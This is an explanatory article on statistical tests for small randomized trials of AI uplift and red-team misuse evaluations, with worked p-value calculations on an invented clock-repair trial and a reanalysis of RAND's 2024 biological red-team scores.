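# Statistical tests for small randomized trials of AI uplift and red-team outcomes

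## What small uplift and red-team trials measure, and what a statistical test adds

An uplift trial measures how much access to an AI model improves people's performance on a task, compared with what they achieve using other resources. This improvement is called uplift. AI developers, government institutes and independent researchers often run these trials to find out whether a model would help someone do harm. If the participants play the part of an attacker, the experiment is also a red-team trial. The word "uplift" has no settled meaning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed standard for these experiments, notes that RAND, an American policy research institute, uses it for any gain in human performance from AI access, while OpenAI has used it for gains from one model version to the next. Only the first meaning fits a randomized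 trial, because the organizers randomize people.

### How a trial runs

Organizers recruit people to stand in for the users they worry about and randomly assign them to an AI arm, which gets the model and usually the internet, or an internet-only arm, which gets the same resources without the model. Everyone attempts the same task under the same time limit. Experts then score the results without knowing which arm produced them, and the organizers compare the arms. Because assignment is random, the arms differ in skill and motivation only by chance, so a difference in scores too large to attribute to chance is evidence that the model had an effect. The unit of randomization is whatever the organizers assign independently (a person, a team or a task), and the effective sample size is the number of units. RAND's red-team study assigned whole teams, so each team counted as one unit.

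*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant that Amazon used for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) planning tasks. A control group plans without the model, and a treatment group plans with it. A crossover group plans without the model on one day and revises the same plan with it on another. "Generative" uplift is the difference between plans written from scratch with and without the model, and "revisionist" uplift is the difference between each crossover plan before and after revision. The revisionist figure is weaker evidence because no group revises a plan without the model, so any improvement could come from the extra day's work.

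### Three kinds of outcome

In this invented example, ten people who have never opened a clock each get a stopped wall clock and a weekend to repair it. Five can use an AI model and the internet, and the other five can use only the internet. Each person keeps a log of what they did and why, and a clockmaker who does not know who had the model rates each log from 1 to 9.

| | Clocks running on Monday | Ratings of the logs | Logs rated 6 or higher |
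|---|---|---|---|
| AI arm | 4 of 5 | 8, 7, 7, 6, 4 | 4 of 5 |
| Internet-only arm | 1 of 5 | 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 | 1 of 5 |

Whether a clock runs is a success-or-failure outcome. The clockmaker's score is an ordinal rating, which means that the order of the scores has meaning but the steps between them need not be equal. A log rated 8 is better than one rated 6, but the step from 6 to 8 may be larger or smaller than the step from 2 to 4. Expert ratings are common where nobody can safely carry out the real task. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, specialists score the accuracy and completeness of each part of a plan on 11-point scales. OpenAI's GPT-4 study used ten-point scales.

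The last column uses a threshold to turn the rating back into a yes or no. This appeals to developers because their safety policies tie deployment to thresholds. But it loses information, since an 8 and a 6 now count the same, and the result depends on the threshold chosen. The arms score 3 and 0 with a threshold of 7, but 4 and 2 with a threshold of 5.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot with ten participants, argues for taking several well-defined measurements along the way instead of reaching one verdict at the end, partly because regulators do not yet face a go/no-go choice. That premise now looks doubtful, because Gupta and colleagues write that their findings fed into decisions about deployment. Taking several measurements gives a much better description of how people use a model, but it also makes a striking difference more likely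 to appear by chance. A trial meant to support a firm claim should therefore name one primary outcome in advance, the measure on which its main conclusion will rest.

### Why the samples stay small

Uplift trials vary widely in size. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners in July and August 2025 about 16 studies (an RCT is a randomized controlled trial). The studies had from under 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. Seven dealt in some way with worst-case misuse. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, so the interviews provide little information about the trials that developers run in-house.

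Money and staff both constrain these trials. According to an organizer writing for METR (2026), an organization that evaluates frontier AI models, the 2025 wet-lab trial cost $1.9 million and took the full attention of four people for more than a year. In the trial, 153 novices did hands-on laboratory work, so it cost about $12,400 per participant. The organizer thinks the main barrier is the shortage of staff who can run such a trial, and that cost is a smaller barrier than people assume. The organizer also says most of the costs are fixed, and that adding another model is straightforward once the participants are there. Adding participants is harder, at least when each of them needs bench space and supervision for eight weeks.

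A team that wants results before a model's release also has limited time to recruit participants. According to METR, developers typically have a few days to a few weeks between the end of a model's training and its planned deployment. Four new frontier models came out while the wet-lab trial was running.

Some of the most relevant participants are hard to recruit, and others, such as actual terrorists, are impossible to recruit. Expert teams are harder to recruit than novices, as the METR author also warns. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed studied legal work with law students because practising lawyers' time cost too much.

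Security vetting narrows the pool further. For *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) also spoke to people who had run uplift studies. Some said that practical constraints might lead an organization to use its own employees as participants, or to admit only people with a security clearance. Participants in a realistic misuse exercise may also learn something hazardous, and careful organizers presumably want to limit how many people do, though they seldom give this reason.

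### What a test adds

Four clocks run in the AI arm and one in the other arm. This gap suggests uplift, but random assignment may have put the handier people in the AI arm. A statistical test measures how often chance alone would produce a gap like this.

The test starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption that there is no effect. In the clock trial, this means that each of the ten people would have had the same outcome in either arm. The five who repaired their clocks would have done so regardless, and the random draw only determined which arm they were in. There are 252 equally likely ways to pick five of the ten people for the AI arm, and 26 of these put at least four of the five successful repairers in it. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis holds, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, which here is 26/252, or about 0.10. It is not the probability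 that the model is useless, which also depends on how plausible uplift was before the trial.

This p-value is one-sided because it counts only the draws that favour the AI arm. A two-sided test also counts draws that favour the internet-only arm just as strongly, which gives 52/252, or about 0.21. One-sided tests suit the safety question fairly well, because making attackers worse at a task is no reason to hold back a model. But AI access can make people worse at a task, and a one-sided test for uplift cannot detect that. Paskov and colleagues call "human uplift study" a misnomer because not every such study finds an improvement. Organizers have to choose between the two tests before they see the data, because picking the favourable side afterwards halves the p-value in this example without adding any evidence.

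The significance level, or alpha, is the p-value at or below which the organizers will declare a result significant. They also choose this in advance, usually at 0.05. The clock trial's result is not significant at that level. With five people per arm, only three results in favour of the AI arm would be: 5 successes to 0, 5 to 1, and 4 to 0. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* proposes an alpha of 0.005 for novel causal claims, because false positives in a young field set bad precedents. No result from a trial with five people per arm could meet that threshold in a two-sided test, since even 5 to 0 has a p-value of 2/252, about 0.008.

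The threshold on the clockmaker's ratings needs to be fixed in advance, for the same reason as alpha. The same ten logs give a one-sided p-value of 0.08 with the threshold at 7, 0.10 at 6 and 0.26 at 5.

A false positive in this trial means announcing uplift when the model doesn't help with clock repair. Alpha is the false positive rate the organizers will tolerate. A false negative means missing uplift that exists. Power is the probability that the test detects an effect of a given size, so a power figure has to be stated with that size. Suppose the model raises a novice's chance of success from 20% to 80%, an enormous effect. Adding up the probabilities of the three passing results gives a power of 38%, so a trial of this size would miss the effect about 62% of the time. If the model raises the chance only to 50%, power falls to 7%.

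The count of 26 draws out of 252 is an example of an exact test. Its p-value comes from the true finite-sample distribution under the test's assumptions, so its false-positive rate cannot exceed alpha. A large-sample test, also called asymptotic, replaces that distribution with an approximation, often a normal curve, which improves as the sample grows. With ten people, the two tests can disagree badly. For 4 successes against 1, the standard large-sample comparison of two proportions gives a one-sided p-value of 0.03, which is significant at 0.05, while the exact test gives 0.10. But if everyone in both arms had an even chance of repairing the clock, the exact test at an alpha of 0.05 would produce a false positive in only about 1% of trials, against 5.5% for the approximation. Statisticians call a test conservative when its real false-positive rate is below alpha, and such a test usually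 has less power as a result.

### What no test repairs

A p-value deals with the luck of the draw. Most of what troubles practitioners lies elsewhere. Paskov and colleagues left statistical validity out of their classification of problems because the difficulties that interviewees reported concerned how to define, identify and generalize an effect, and not how to estimate it. (The statistics of these trials may still be poor. The practitioners who spoke to McCaslin and colleagues did bring up sample size and power.)

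Unrepresentative participants are one such difficulty. Employees of an AI company may be more technically sophisticated than many attackers, and people with a security clearance may know the subject far better. Participants may also differ from attackers in their skill with AI. METR reports that 40% of participants in the wet-lab trial never uploaded an image to a model, although pictures of a failing experiment might have helped the model find the fault. People with six months of practice might get more uplift than such participants do. Even a very small p-value does not show that one group's result applies to another.

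Participants in the internet-only arm may also use AI. Patients in the control arm of a drug trial can rarely obtain the drug, but anyone can open a chatbot at home, and ordinary search engines now return AI-written answers. If one of the unsuccessful clock repairers used AI and succeeded, the result would become 4 against 2 and the one-sided p-value would rise from 0.10 to 0.26. Such breaches usually shrink the measured uplift, so a safety test may understate the risk. Organizers can lend out locked-down laptops, monitor their use, or offer an amnesty after the study so that people admit to breaches and the analysts can exclude their data. Paskov and colleagues point out that paying for good performance imitates a real attacker's motivation but also gives the internet-only arm a reason to cheat.

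AI can also raise scores by making prose more fluent or wordy without any gain in competence, a risk that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists among its threats to validity. Suppose the one clock in the AI arm that did not run belongs to a participant whose log was rated 7. The clockmaker scored blind and in good faith, yet under the rubric a convincing account of a failed repair still earned a high score. Misuse trials that stop at a written plan cannot catch this error because they never test whether the plan works, and many of the practitioners whom McCaslin and colleagues interviewed considered paper exercises a highly dubious substitute for the real thing. Hands-on tasks can be unrealistic too. Paskov and colleagues quote a practitioner working on a cybersecurity trial who said of such tasks, "if it's not realistic, then who cares about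 the uplift that's given?"

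## Exact p-values from the random assignment

Counting 26 draws out of 252 in the clock trial is an example of a randomization test. *Randomization Inference* (Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh, 2024) retells the tea-tasting experiment that R. A. Fisher used to explain the method in 1935. A colleague claims to be able to tell whether the milk or the tea went into a cup first. Fisher prepares eight cups, four of each kind, and serves them in random order. There are 70 ways to divide eight cups into two groups of four, so someone who is only guessing gets every cup right with probability 1/70, or 0.014. If the colleague mistakes one cup of each kind, the evidence is weak, because 17 of the 70 divisions are at least that good and the p-value rises to 0.24. Fisher could calculate these probabilities from the random order alone, without a theory of how people taste tea, and the random assignment in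 an uplift trial allows the same kind of calculation.

### The test as an algorithm

For a trial with two arms, the test takes four steps.

1. Before seeing the data, choose a statistic that grows with uplift, such as the AI arm's mean score minus the internet-only arm's. After the trial, compute it for the actual assignment.
2. Keep every participant's outcome as it is, as the null hypothesis allows, and move only the arm labels.
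3. List every assignment that the design allowed, and recompute the statistic for each.
4. Count the assignments whose statistic is at least as large as the observed one, including the actual assignment, and divide by the length of the list. This is the one-sided p-value.

The clockmaker's ratings average 6.4 in the AI arm and 4.0 in the internet-only arm, a difference of 2.4 points. Of the 252 ways to pick five people for the AI arm, nine give a difference at least that large, so the p-value is 9/252, or 0.036.

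At most 12 of the 252 assignments can have a p-value of 0.05 or less (12/252 is 0.048), so the probability of a false positive is at most 4.8%. Another version of the test raises this rate to exactly 5% by deciding borderline results at random. Few people would want a random draw to decide whether a model counts as dangerous, and analysts normally accept the slightly conservative version.

The guarantee holds for any statistic, but the choice of statistic determines what the test can detect. For the same ten people, the exact p-value is 0.10 if the analyst counts running clocks and 0.036 if the analyst averages ratings. An analyst who computes both and reports the smaller one loses the guarantee. Averaging also treats the steps between ratings as equal. This doesn't affect the false-positive rate, but it is one reason many analysts prefer a test on ranks.

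### The smallest p-value a design allows

The actual assignment is always counted among those with a result at least as extreme as the observed one, so the p-value cannot fall below 1 divided by the number of possible assignments. Organizers can calculate this minimum before they recruit anyone.

| Design | Possible assignments | Smallest one-sided p | Smallest two-sided p (doubled) |
|---|---|---|---|
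| 3 against 3 | 20 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| 4 against 4 | 70 | 0.014 | 0.029 |
| 5 against 5 | 252 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| 2 against 8 | 45 | 0.022 | 0.044 |
| 5 pairs, with a coin toss in each | 32 | 0.031 | 0.063 |

With three people per arm, a perfect result (three successes against none) gives a one-sided p-value of exactly 0.05, and no result can be significant at that level in a two-sided test. The smallest possible p-value is more than five times as high when ten people are split 2 and 8 as when they are split evenly.

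These minimum p-values assume that no other assignment ties with the most extreme one, but success-or-failure outcomes produce many ties. If four clocks run in the AI arm and none in the other, the p-value is 6/252, or 0.024, because any of the six people who failed could have filled the fifth place in the AI arm. This is the smallest p-value possible with four successes.

### Matching the list to the real draw

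The p-value depends on which assignments were possible, so the list in step 3 has to contain the assignments that the organizers' own randomization procedure could have produced. *Randomization-based Inference for Bernoulli-Trial Experiments and Implications for Observational Studies* (2017) uses the same three-step procedure for every design it covers and changes only the assignment probabilities.

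Suppose the organizers of another clock trial pair up ten people by their skill with small tools and then toss a coin within each pair. The AI-arm members score 9, 7, 5, 3 and 2, and their partners score 8, 6, 4, 2 and 1, so the AI-arm member is ahead by one point in every pair. The coins could have fallen in 32 ways, and only the actual way favours the AI arm this strongly, so the p-value is 1/32, or 0.031. An analyst who forgets the pairs and reshuffles all ten people finds that 83 of 252 assignments favour the AI arm at least as strongly, for a p-value of 0.33. Most of those 252 assignments put both members of some pair in the same arm, which the coin tosses could never have done, and the large differences in skill between pairs then hide the consistent one-point gain.

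Ignoring teams can be a much more dangerous mistake. The test has to reshuffle labels among the same units that the organizers randomized. If the ten people had worked as two teams of five, and one coin toss had given one team the model, there would be only two possible assignments, and no result could have a p-value below 0.5. Reshuffling individuals would wrongly count 252 possible assignments, and could give a p-value of 0.004 even if the difference came from one good repairer helping four teammates.

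If the organizers toss a coin separately for each of ten people, there are 1,024 possible assignments, and the arms may be unequal. Ritzwoller and colleagues show that the analyst can still consider only assignments with the actual arm sizes. If the procedure makes some assignments more likely than others, the analyst adds up their probabilities instead of counting assignments. If the organizers redrew until the arms looked balanced, the list of possible assignments must leave out those they would have rejected. The analyst needs a record of the procedure to do this, so organizers should keep the code that made the draw.

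### RAND's red-team study, reworked

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a RAND red-team study, is useful here because it gives every team's score. It tested models available in the summer of 2023, so its findings are weak evidence about current ones. The study used 12 "red cells" of three researchers, who played attackers and wrote a plan. Each cell had seven weeks, with at most 80 hours of work per member. Three cells worked on each of four fictional scenarios. One had only the internet, one also had a model the report calls LLM A, and one had LLM B.

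Eight adjudicators scored the plans from 1 to 9. Four scored biological feasibility and four scored operational feasibility, once before a two-day discussion and again after it. A plan's viability score is the geometric mean of its two feasibility scores (the square root of their product), which penalizes a plan that is strong on one and very weak on the other. Using eight adjudicators makes each score steadier but doesn't increase the trial's sample size, which is still 12 units.

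| Scenario | Internet only | With LLM A | With LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

Three more cells, all with AI access, worked on scenario 3. They differed from the red cells in expertise and had no internet-only counterparts. One also started late and skipped the formal adjudication. Mouton and colleagues left all three out of the main comparison, and the calculation below also excludes them.

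The eight AI cells scored 0.22 points lower on average than the four internet-only cells, with a p-value of 0.64. The RAND report's note on t-values does not name the test. Welch's t-test, a large-sample comparison of two means that lets the arms have different variances, reproduces both the reported t of -0.49 and the p-value when applied to the 12 scores as two independent groups. The older t-test, which assumes equal variances, gives a t of -0.41. RAND therefore seems to have used Welch's test and ignored the scenarios.

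A randomization test can account for them. Within each of the four scenarios, any of the three cells could have been the internet-only one, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 assignments. Swapping LLM A and LLM B makes no difference to a comparison between AI and no AI. The draw also decided which cells got which scenario, but the test has to keep the scenarios fixed, because the null hypothesis concerns only AI access and implies nothing about how a cell would have scored on a different scenario.

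In 56 of the 81 assignments, the AI cells do at least as well relative to the internet-only cells as they did in the actual trial, so the one-sided p-value for uplift is 56/81, or 0.69. They do as badly or worse in 27 assignments, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.33 in the other direction. Doubling that gives a two-sided p-value of 0.67. Counting every assignment with a difference of at least 0.22 in either direction instead gives 53/81, or 0.65. These p-values are close to RAND's 0.64, and none of them is evidence that the models were harmless.

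The counts of 56 and 27 add up to 83 rather than 81 because both include the actual assignment and another that ties with it only because RAND rounded the scores to two decimals. Recomputing the viability scores from the separate biological and operational scores breaks the tie and lowers the p-value for uplift to 55/81, or 0.68. The change is trivial here, but near 0.05 a rounding tie could determine whether a result is significant, so analysts should use unrounded scores.

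An analyst who ignored the scenarios would list all 495 ways to choose four internet-only cells out of 12 and get a p-value of 0.67. This mistake barely changes the p-value here, unlike in the paired clock trial, but nobody could have known that in advance.

The smallest one-sided p-value the study could have produced is 1/81, or 0.012. It would have done so only if the internet-only cell had come last in all four scenarios. With these 12 scores, four of the 81 possible assignments would have given a one-sided p-value below 0.05, and in each of those four the AI cells lead by at least 0.76 points.

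RAND also compared each model separately with the internet-only cells and reported p-values of 0.87 for LLM A and 0.25 for LLM B. Each comparison has one pair of cells per scenario and only 16 possible assignments. The exact two-sided p-values are 14/16 (0.88) for LLM A and 6/16 (0.38) for LLM B. The smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/16 (0.0625), so neither model's effect could have been significant at 0.05 in an exact test, however large it was.

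### When there are too many assignments to list

A trial with 20 people in each of two arms has about 138 billion possible assignments. The analyst can use a computer to sample assignments at random, following the same procedure as the original draw, instead of computing the statistic for every one. If b of the B sampled assignments have a statistic at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is (b + 1)/(B + 1).

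The ones added to b and B represent the actual assignment. Under the null hypothesis, it is one more draw from the same procedure, so it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all B + 1 draws. The more obvious formula, b/B, estimates the p-value without allowing for the uncertainty of the estimate. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) calculates the resulting false positive rate for a continuous statistic. With 20 sampled assignments and an alpha of 0.05, the rate is 2/21, or 9.5%. With 1,000 sampled assignments, it is 5.1%, and the excess hardly matters for a single test.

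It matters more when a trial has many outcomes, because b/B can be exactly zero and no correction for multiple comparisons can raise a zero. In Phipson and Smyth's example from genetics, researchers may test 30,000 genes with 1,000 permutations each, and about 30 genes would get a p-value of zero even if none had any effect. Uplift trials measure far fewer things, but it is still worth asking how the analyst computed a p-value reported as 0.000.

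*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) shows that the formula with the added ones is exact if the sampled assignments all differ from each other and from the actual assignment. Most software allows repeats, which makes the p-value slightly too large and the test conservative. The error can be large when there are few possible assignments, but then the analyst can list them all instead of sampling.

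Sampling also adds some noise to the p-value. With 999 draws, a p-value near 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.007, so two analysts with the same data could reach opposite conclusions. With 99,999 draws, the standard error falls to 0.0007. The extra computing costs little compared with a trial, so there is little reason to stop at 999.

### No effect on anyone, or no effect on average

Step 2 of the algorithm requires knowing how each participant would have scored in the other arm. If the model has no effect on anyone, which statisticians call a sharp hypothesis, each missing score equals the observed one. The missing scores remain unknown under the weak hypothesis that the model has no effect on average. Suppose a model adds two points to the ratings of five people and takes two points from the ratings of five others. The average effect is zero, but all ten would have scored differently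 in the other arm, so reshuffling the data no longer reproduces the results of other random assignments.

A plain randomization test is exact only for the sharp hypothesis. *A Primer on the Analysis of Randomized Experiments* (2024) makes the same distinction and adds that, with a suitable statistic, the test is also valid for the weak hypothesis in large samples. (A sharp hypothesis need not say that the effect is zero. To test whether the model adds exactly one point for everyone, the analyst subtracts a point from each AI-arm score and then reshuffles as before.)

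The sharp hypothesis is of some interest in its own right for misuse, because a model that helps a few capable people and slows down everyone else could be dangerous even if its average effect is zero. But a test that compares means is poor at detecting this, since effects that cancel out leave no difference in means, however many people take part. Developers also usually mean an average effect when they announce uplift.

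Rejecting "no effect on anyone" can mislead an analyst who then reports an average effect. In large samples, the true variance of the difference in means is the AI arm's variance divided by the AI arm's size, plus the internet-only arm's variance divided by that arm's size. Formulas in *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests* (Chung and Romano, 2013) imply that reshuffling instead divides each arm's variance by the other arm's size. This makes no difference when the arms are the same size, but it can make the test seriously misleading about the average effect when they are not.

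Suppose the AI arm is half the size of the internet-only arm and its scores have three times the standard deviation, because some people use the model well and others use it poorly. If the two means are equal, a one-sided test at 0.05 will give a false positive about 10.5% of the time. If the more variable AI arm is instead twice the size of the other, the rate falls to about 1.5%, and the test will miss real effects. RAND's study was closer to the second case, with eight AI cells and four internet-only cells, whose scores had standard deviations of about 1.0 and 0.6 respectively.

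### The studentized repair and its limits

The usual repair is to studentize the statistic, which means dividing the difference in means by its estimated standard error:

t = (mean₁ − mean₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here s₁² and s₂² are the variances of the scores in the two arms, and n₁ and n₂ are the arm sizes. The analyst recomputes the whole ratio, including the standard error, for every assignment. In large samples, the ratio's true distribution under equal means and its distribution across reshuffles both approach the standard normal curve, so the mismatch disappears. The test also remains exact for the sharp hypothesis, because that guarantee holds for any statistic. *Randomization Tests for Weak Null Hypotheses in Randomized Experiments* (Wu and Ding, 2018) proves a similar result that treats the participants as fixed and only the assignment as random, which suits trials whose participants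 are not a random sample from a larger population. In that setting, the test is conservative for the average effect in large samples. The paper also extends the method to stratified and clustered designs.

Ritzwoller and colleagues compared the plain and studentized tests on earnings data in samples of 100 people, after adjusting the data so that the two groups had equal means. The plain test rejected too often, while the studentized test rejected at close to the intended rate. But a sample of 100 is large for a red-team trial.

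Chung and Romano simulated smaller samples, using medians instead of means. In one simulation, the two groups came from normal distributions with the same median but different spreads, and the test was one-sided at 0.05. With five observations per group, the false-positive rate was 10.8% for the plain test and 8.0% for the studentized one. With groups of 13 and 21, studentizing lowered the rate only from 15.2% to 14.6%. With 401 per group, it lowered the rate from 22.5% to 5.3%, close to the intended 5%. In another simulation with five per group, studentizing raised the rate slightly, from 6.5% to 7.1%.

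Medians are a hard case because their standard errors are difficult to estimate and equal group sizes do not protect the plain test. The repair should work better for means, but a standard error estimated from four or five scores is very rough, and no theorem guarantees the false-positive rate for an average effect at that sample size. Organizers who care about the average effect probably gain more from making the arms equal in size than from the repair.

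Studentizing also needs some variation within each arm, which Wu and Ding assume for every possible assignment. Small trials with success-or-failure outcomes easily break this assumption. If all five people in the AI arm repair their clocks and nobody in the other arm does, neither arm has any variation, so the standard error is zero and the ratio is undefined, even though this is the strongest result the trial could produce. Researchers should state in advance, in the analysis plan, that such an assignment counts as the most extreme in its direction. This keeps the p-value for five successes against none at 1/252.

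## Comparing success rates in two small groups

Suppose ten new people take part in the clock trial, five in each arm. Four people in the AI arm repair their clocks, and nobody in the internet-only arm does. These results form a 2 × 2 table, with two arms and two outcomes. Six common tests can analyze this table, each using a different calculation.

| Test | One-sided p-value for 4 of 5 against 0 of 5 |
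|---|---|
| Score test, uncorrected | 0.005 |
| Barnard's test | 0.011 |
| Boschloo's test | 0.011 |
| Mid-p value | 0.012 |
| Fisher's exact test | 0.024 |
| Score test with Yates's correction | 0.026 |

All six p-values are below 0.05, but the largest is about five times the smallest. With slightly weaker results, only some of the p-values are significant.

### Fisher's exact test

Under the null hypothesis, the draw could not change the total of four successes. It only decided how many of the four landed in the AI arm. There are 210 ways to place four successes among ten people, all equally likely. In general, with arms of n₁ and n₂ people and s successes in total, the probability of k successes in the AI arm is

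C(n₁, k) × C(n₂, s − k) / C(n₁ + n₂, s)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. This is the hypergeometric distribution. For the clock repairers, it gives probabilities of 5/210, 50/210, 100/210, 50/210 and 5/210 for zero to four successes in the AI arm. No result with four successes is more extreme than the observed one, so the p-value is 5/210, or 0.024. This equals the 6/252 from counting assignments, because Fisher's test is the randomization test for a success-or-failure outcome.

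The next-best result, three successes against one, has a p-value of 55/210, or 0.26. Fisher's test is conservative because there are gaps between its possible p-values. With four successes in total, none falls between 0.024 and 0.26, so an analyst who chooses an alpha of 0.05 is actually testing at 0.024.

A two-sided test also needs a rule for counting results in the other direction. Yates (1984), in *Tests of Significance for 2 × 2 Contingency Tables*, argues for doubling the one-sided p-value. Common software by default adds up the probabilities of all results no more likely than the observed one. Both rules give 0.048 here, and they always agree when the arms are the same size. With unequal arms they can differ, and other exact rules differ more. For 8 successes out of 14 against 1 out of 7, Fay and Hunsberger (2019), in *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem*,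 get 0.157 by doubling, 0.159 by adding and 0.087 by a third exact method. An analysis plan that specifies only a "two-sided exact test" therefore doesn't determine which method to use.

### Barnard's and Boschloo's tests

Barnard's test lets the total number of successes vary by chance. Each arm can have zero to five successes, so there are 36 possible results instead of five. The null hypothesis is that everyone in both arms has the same unknown probability of success, r.

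This creates two problems. The first is ranking, since it isn't obvious whether 5 against 1 is stronger evidence than 4 against 0. When the probabilities depend on an unknown rate, as Barnard (1947) pointed out, the statistician has to put the results in order before there can be a test at all. One common choice is the score statistic:

z = (difference in success rates) / √(p̄(1 − p̄)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

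where p̄ is the success rate of both arms together. For 4 against 0, the difference is 0.8 and p̄ is 0.4, so z is 2.58. A result of 5 against 1 has the same z, and 5 against 0 has a z of 3.16. Every other result has a lower z, so these three are the results at least as extreme as the observed one.

The second problem is that r is unknown. The probability of getting one of the three results is

5r⁴(1 − r)⁶ + 5r⁶(1 − r)⁴ + r⁵(1 − r)⁵

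This is 0.002 if r is 0.2 and reaches its maximum of 11/1024, or 0.011, when r is one half. Barnard's test takes the maximum as the p-value, so the false-positive rate cannot exceed alpha whatever r is. (Barnard's own 1947 test builds its ranking one result at a time, always adding the result that keeps the maximum lowest. Fay and Hunsberger note that people use the name "Barnard's test" for the whole family, so a report should state the ranking.)

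Boschloo's test, from 1970, differs only in ranking results by their Fisher p-values. These are 0.004 for 5 against 0, 0.024 for both 4 against 0 and 5 against 1, and at least 0.083 for every other result. The same three results therefore count, and the p-value is again 11/1024. The two rankings can differ in trials that are larger or have unequal groups. Boschloo's p-value is never larger than Fisher's, because the probability of a Fisher p-value of 0.024 or less is at most 0.024 for any r. Any result that is significant by Fisher's test is therefore also significant by Boschloo's.

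Fisher's test gives 0.024 rather than 0.011 because it considers only trials with four successes in total, while the lower figure averages over all possible totals. When r is one half, 210 in 1,024 trials have four successes, and 5 of those 210 have all four in the AI arm. Totals of five and six add 1 and 5 more trials with results that rank at least as high as 4 against 0. The remaining totals, which make up 34% of trials, add none. A result this extreme is therefore relatively common among trials with four successes (5 in 210) compared with all trials (11 in 1,024).

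### The mid-p value and the two score tests

The mid-p value is Fisher's p-value with only half the probability of the observed result counted. Here it is half of 5/210, or 0.012. Counting half offsets the gaps between possible p-values. The mid-p value is often close to the p-value from a good unconditional test, such as Barnard's or Boschloo's, which lets the total number of successes vary, and it is close in this example.

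The uncorrected score test takes its p-value from a normal curve, which is a poor approximation for ten people. A z of 2.58 gives 0.005, less than half of Barnard's p-value, although Barnard's test used the same z for its ranking. With four successes in total, the expected number in the AI arm is two, and the score test uses a standard deviation of 0.77. Because the number of successes must be whole, the probability of exactly four corresponds to the area under the curve from 3.5 to 4.5. The uncorrected test counts only the area above 4, which leaves out more than four-fifths of that area because the curve falls steeply there. Yates's correction, proposed in 1934, starts at 3.5, which is 1.94 standard deviations above the mean and gives 0.026. The correction makes the curve approximate Fisher's test, so it doesn't help someone who finds Fisher's test too conservative.

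### Should the total be treated as fixed?

G. A. Barnard opened the dispute in a note to *Nature*, *A New Test for 2 × 2 Tables* (1945). Suppose all three people in one group succeed and all three in the other fail. Fisher's test gives 1/20, because there are 20 ways to place three successes among six people. Barnard calculated the probability as r³(1 − r)³, where r is the chance of success shared by both groups, and this is never more than 1/64. That maximum is Fisher's 1/20 multiplied by 20/64, the probability of exactly three successes among six people who each have an even chance, and the dispute is about whether the p-value should include that factor.

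Yates admitted in *Contingency Tables* (1934) that nobody had yet shown that Fisher's test could treat the totals as constant. Fisher argued in 1935 that the total number of successes gives almost no information about which group did better, or whether either did. Like a sample size, it only determines how informative the trial can be, so the p-value should be calculated among trials with the same total. He also used this argument to answer Barnard.

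Yates (1984) supports this with a bet. Two people bet on whether one group of five will beat the other by at least three successes when everyone has an even chance of success. Over all totals the probability is 56/1024, or 5.5%, so fair odds are about 17 to 1. But someone who has seen the total number of successes knows that the probability is 10.3% if the total is five, 8.3% if it is three or seven, 2.4% if it is four or six, and zero otherwise. This person can bet only when the total is three, five or seven, and expect to profit from an opponent who relies on the overall odds. An analyst always knows the total, so quoting the overall probability ignores relevant information.

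Barnard changed his mind in 1949 and accepted that only results with the observed totals should count, which Fisher reported with satisfaction in 1956. In the discussion of Yates's 1984 paper, Barnard estimated how much information is lost by conditioning (treating the total number of successes as fixed) in his old example of 3 against 0. For one representative effect, the split of successes between the groups carried almost 14 times as much information as the total, measured by log-likelihood ratios.

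Many statisticians were not persuaded, because the organizers of a trial do not fix the total number of successes, and treating it as fixed leaves so few possible p-values that the test misses real effects. *Conditional and Unconditional Tests (and Sample Size) Based on Multiple Comparisons* reports that conditioning can lose up to 26% of the information, far more than in Barnard's example. Yates replied that power at a fixed alpha is the wrong measure, because researchers should report the p-value itself and let readers judge. This is good advice for a scientific paper but less helpful to a developer who has promised to act if a result passes a threshold.

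The design of uplift trials favours Fisher's exact test. Participants are usually volunteers, not a random sample of attackers, but the organizers assign them to arms at random. If the treatment affects no one, the total number of successes is the same whatever the assignment. Yates reports that even Oscar Kempthorne, who defended unconditional tests for samples from two populations, considered only the exact test appropriate for a randomized comparison.

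With five people per arm and a one-sided alpha of 0.05, a result of 3 successes against 0 is significant under Barnard's test (p = 0.031). Suppose exactly three of the ten recruits would repair their clocks with or without the model. Random assignment puts all three in the AI arm in 10 of 120 cases, so the false-positive rate for this group is 8.3%. Barnard's test still keeps the rate within 5% on average over many new groups, because the rate is 2.4% or less in groups with four, five or six such people. Organizers who want a guarantee for the people they recruited need Fisher's test. If they are willing to treat recruits as independent draws from a larger pool, they can gain power by using an unconditional test such as Barnard's.

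### How much power is at stake

With five people per arm and a one-sided alpha of 0.05, two results are significant under Barnard's test, Boschloo's test and the mid-p value but not under Fisher's test: 3 successes to 0, and 5 to 2. If the model raises the success rate from 20% to 80%, these two results increase the power from 38% to 51%. The gain matters much more for a task that people cannot do without help. If the model raises the success rate from zero to 40%, Fisher's test has a power of only 9%, because at least four people in the AI arm must succeed, while the other three tests have a power of 32%. At an alpha of 0.025, the choice of test makes no difference because the same results are significant under all four.

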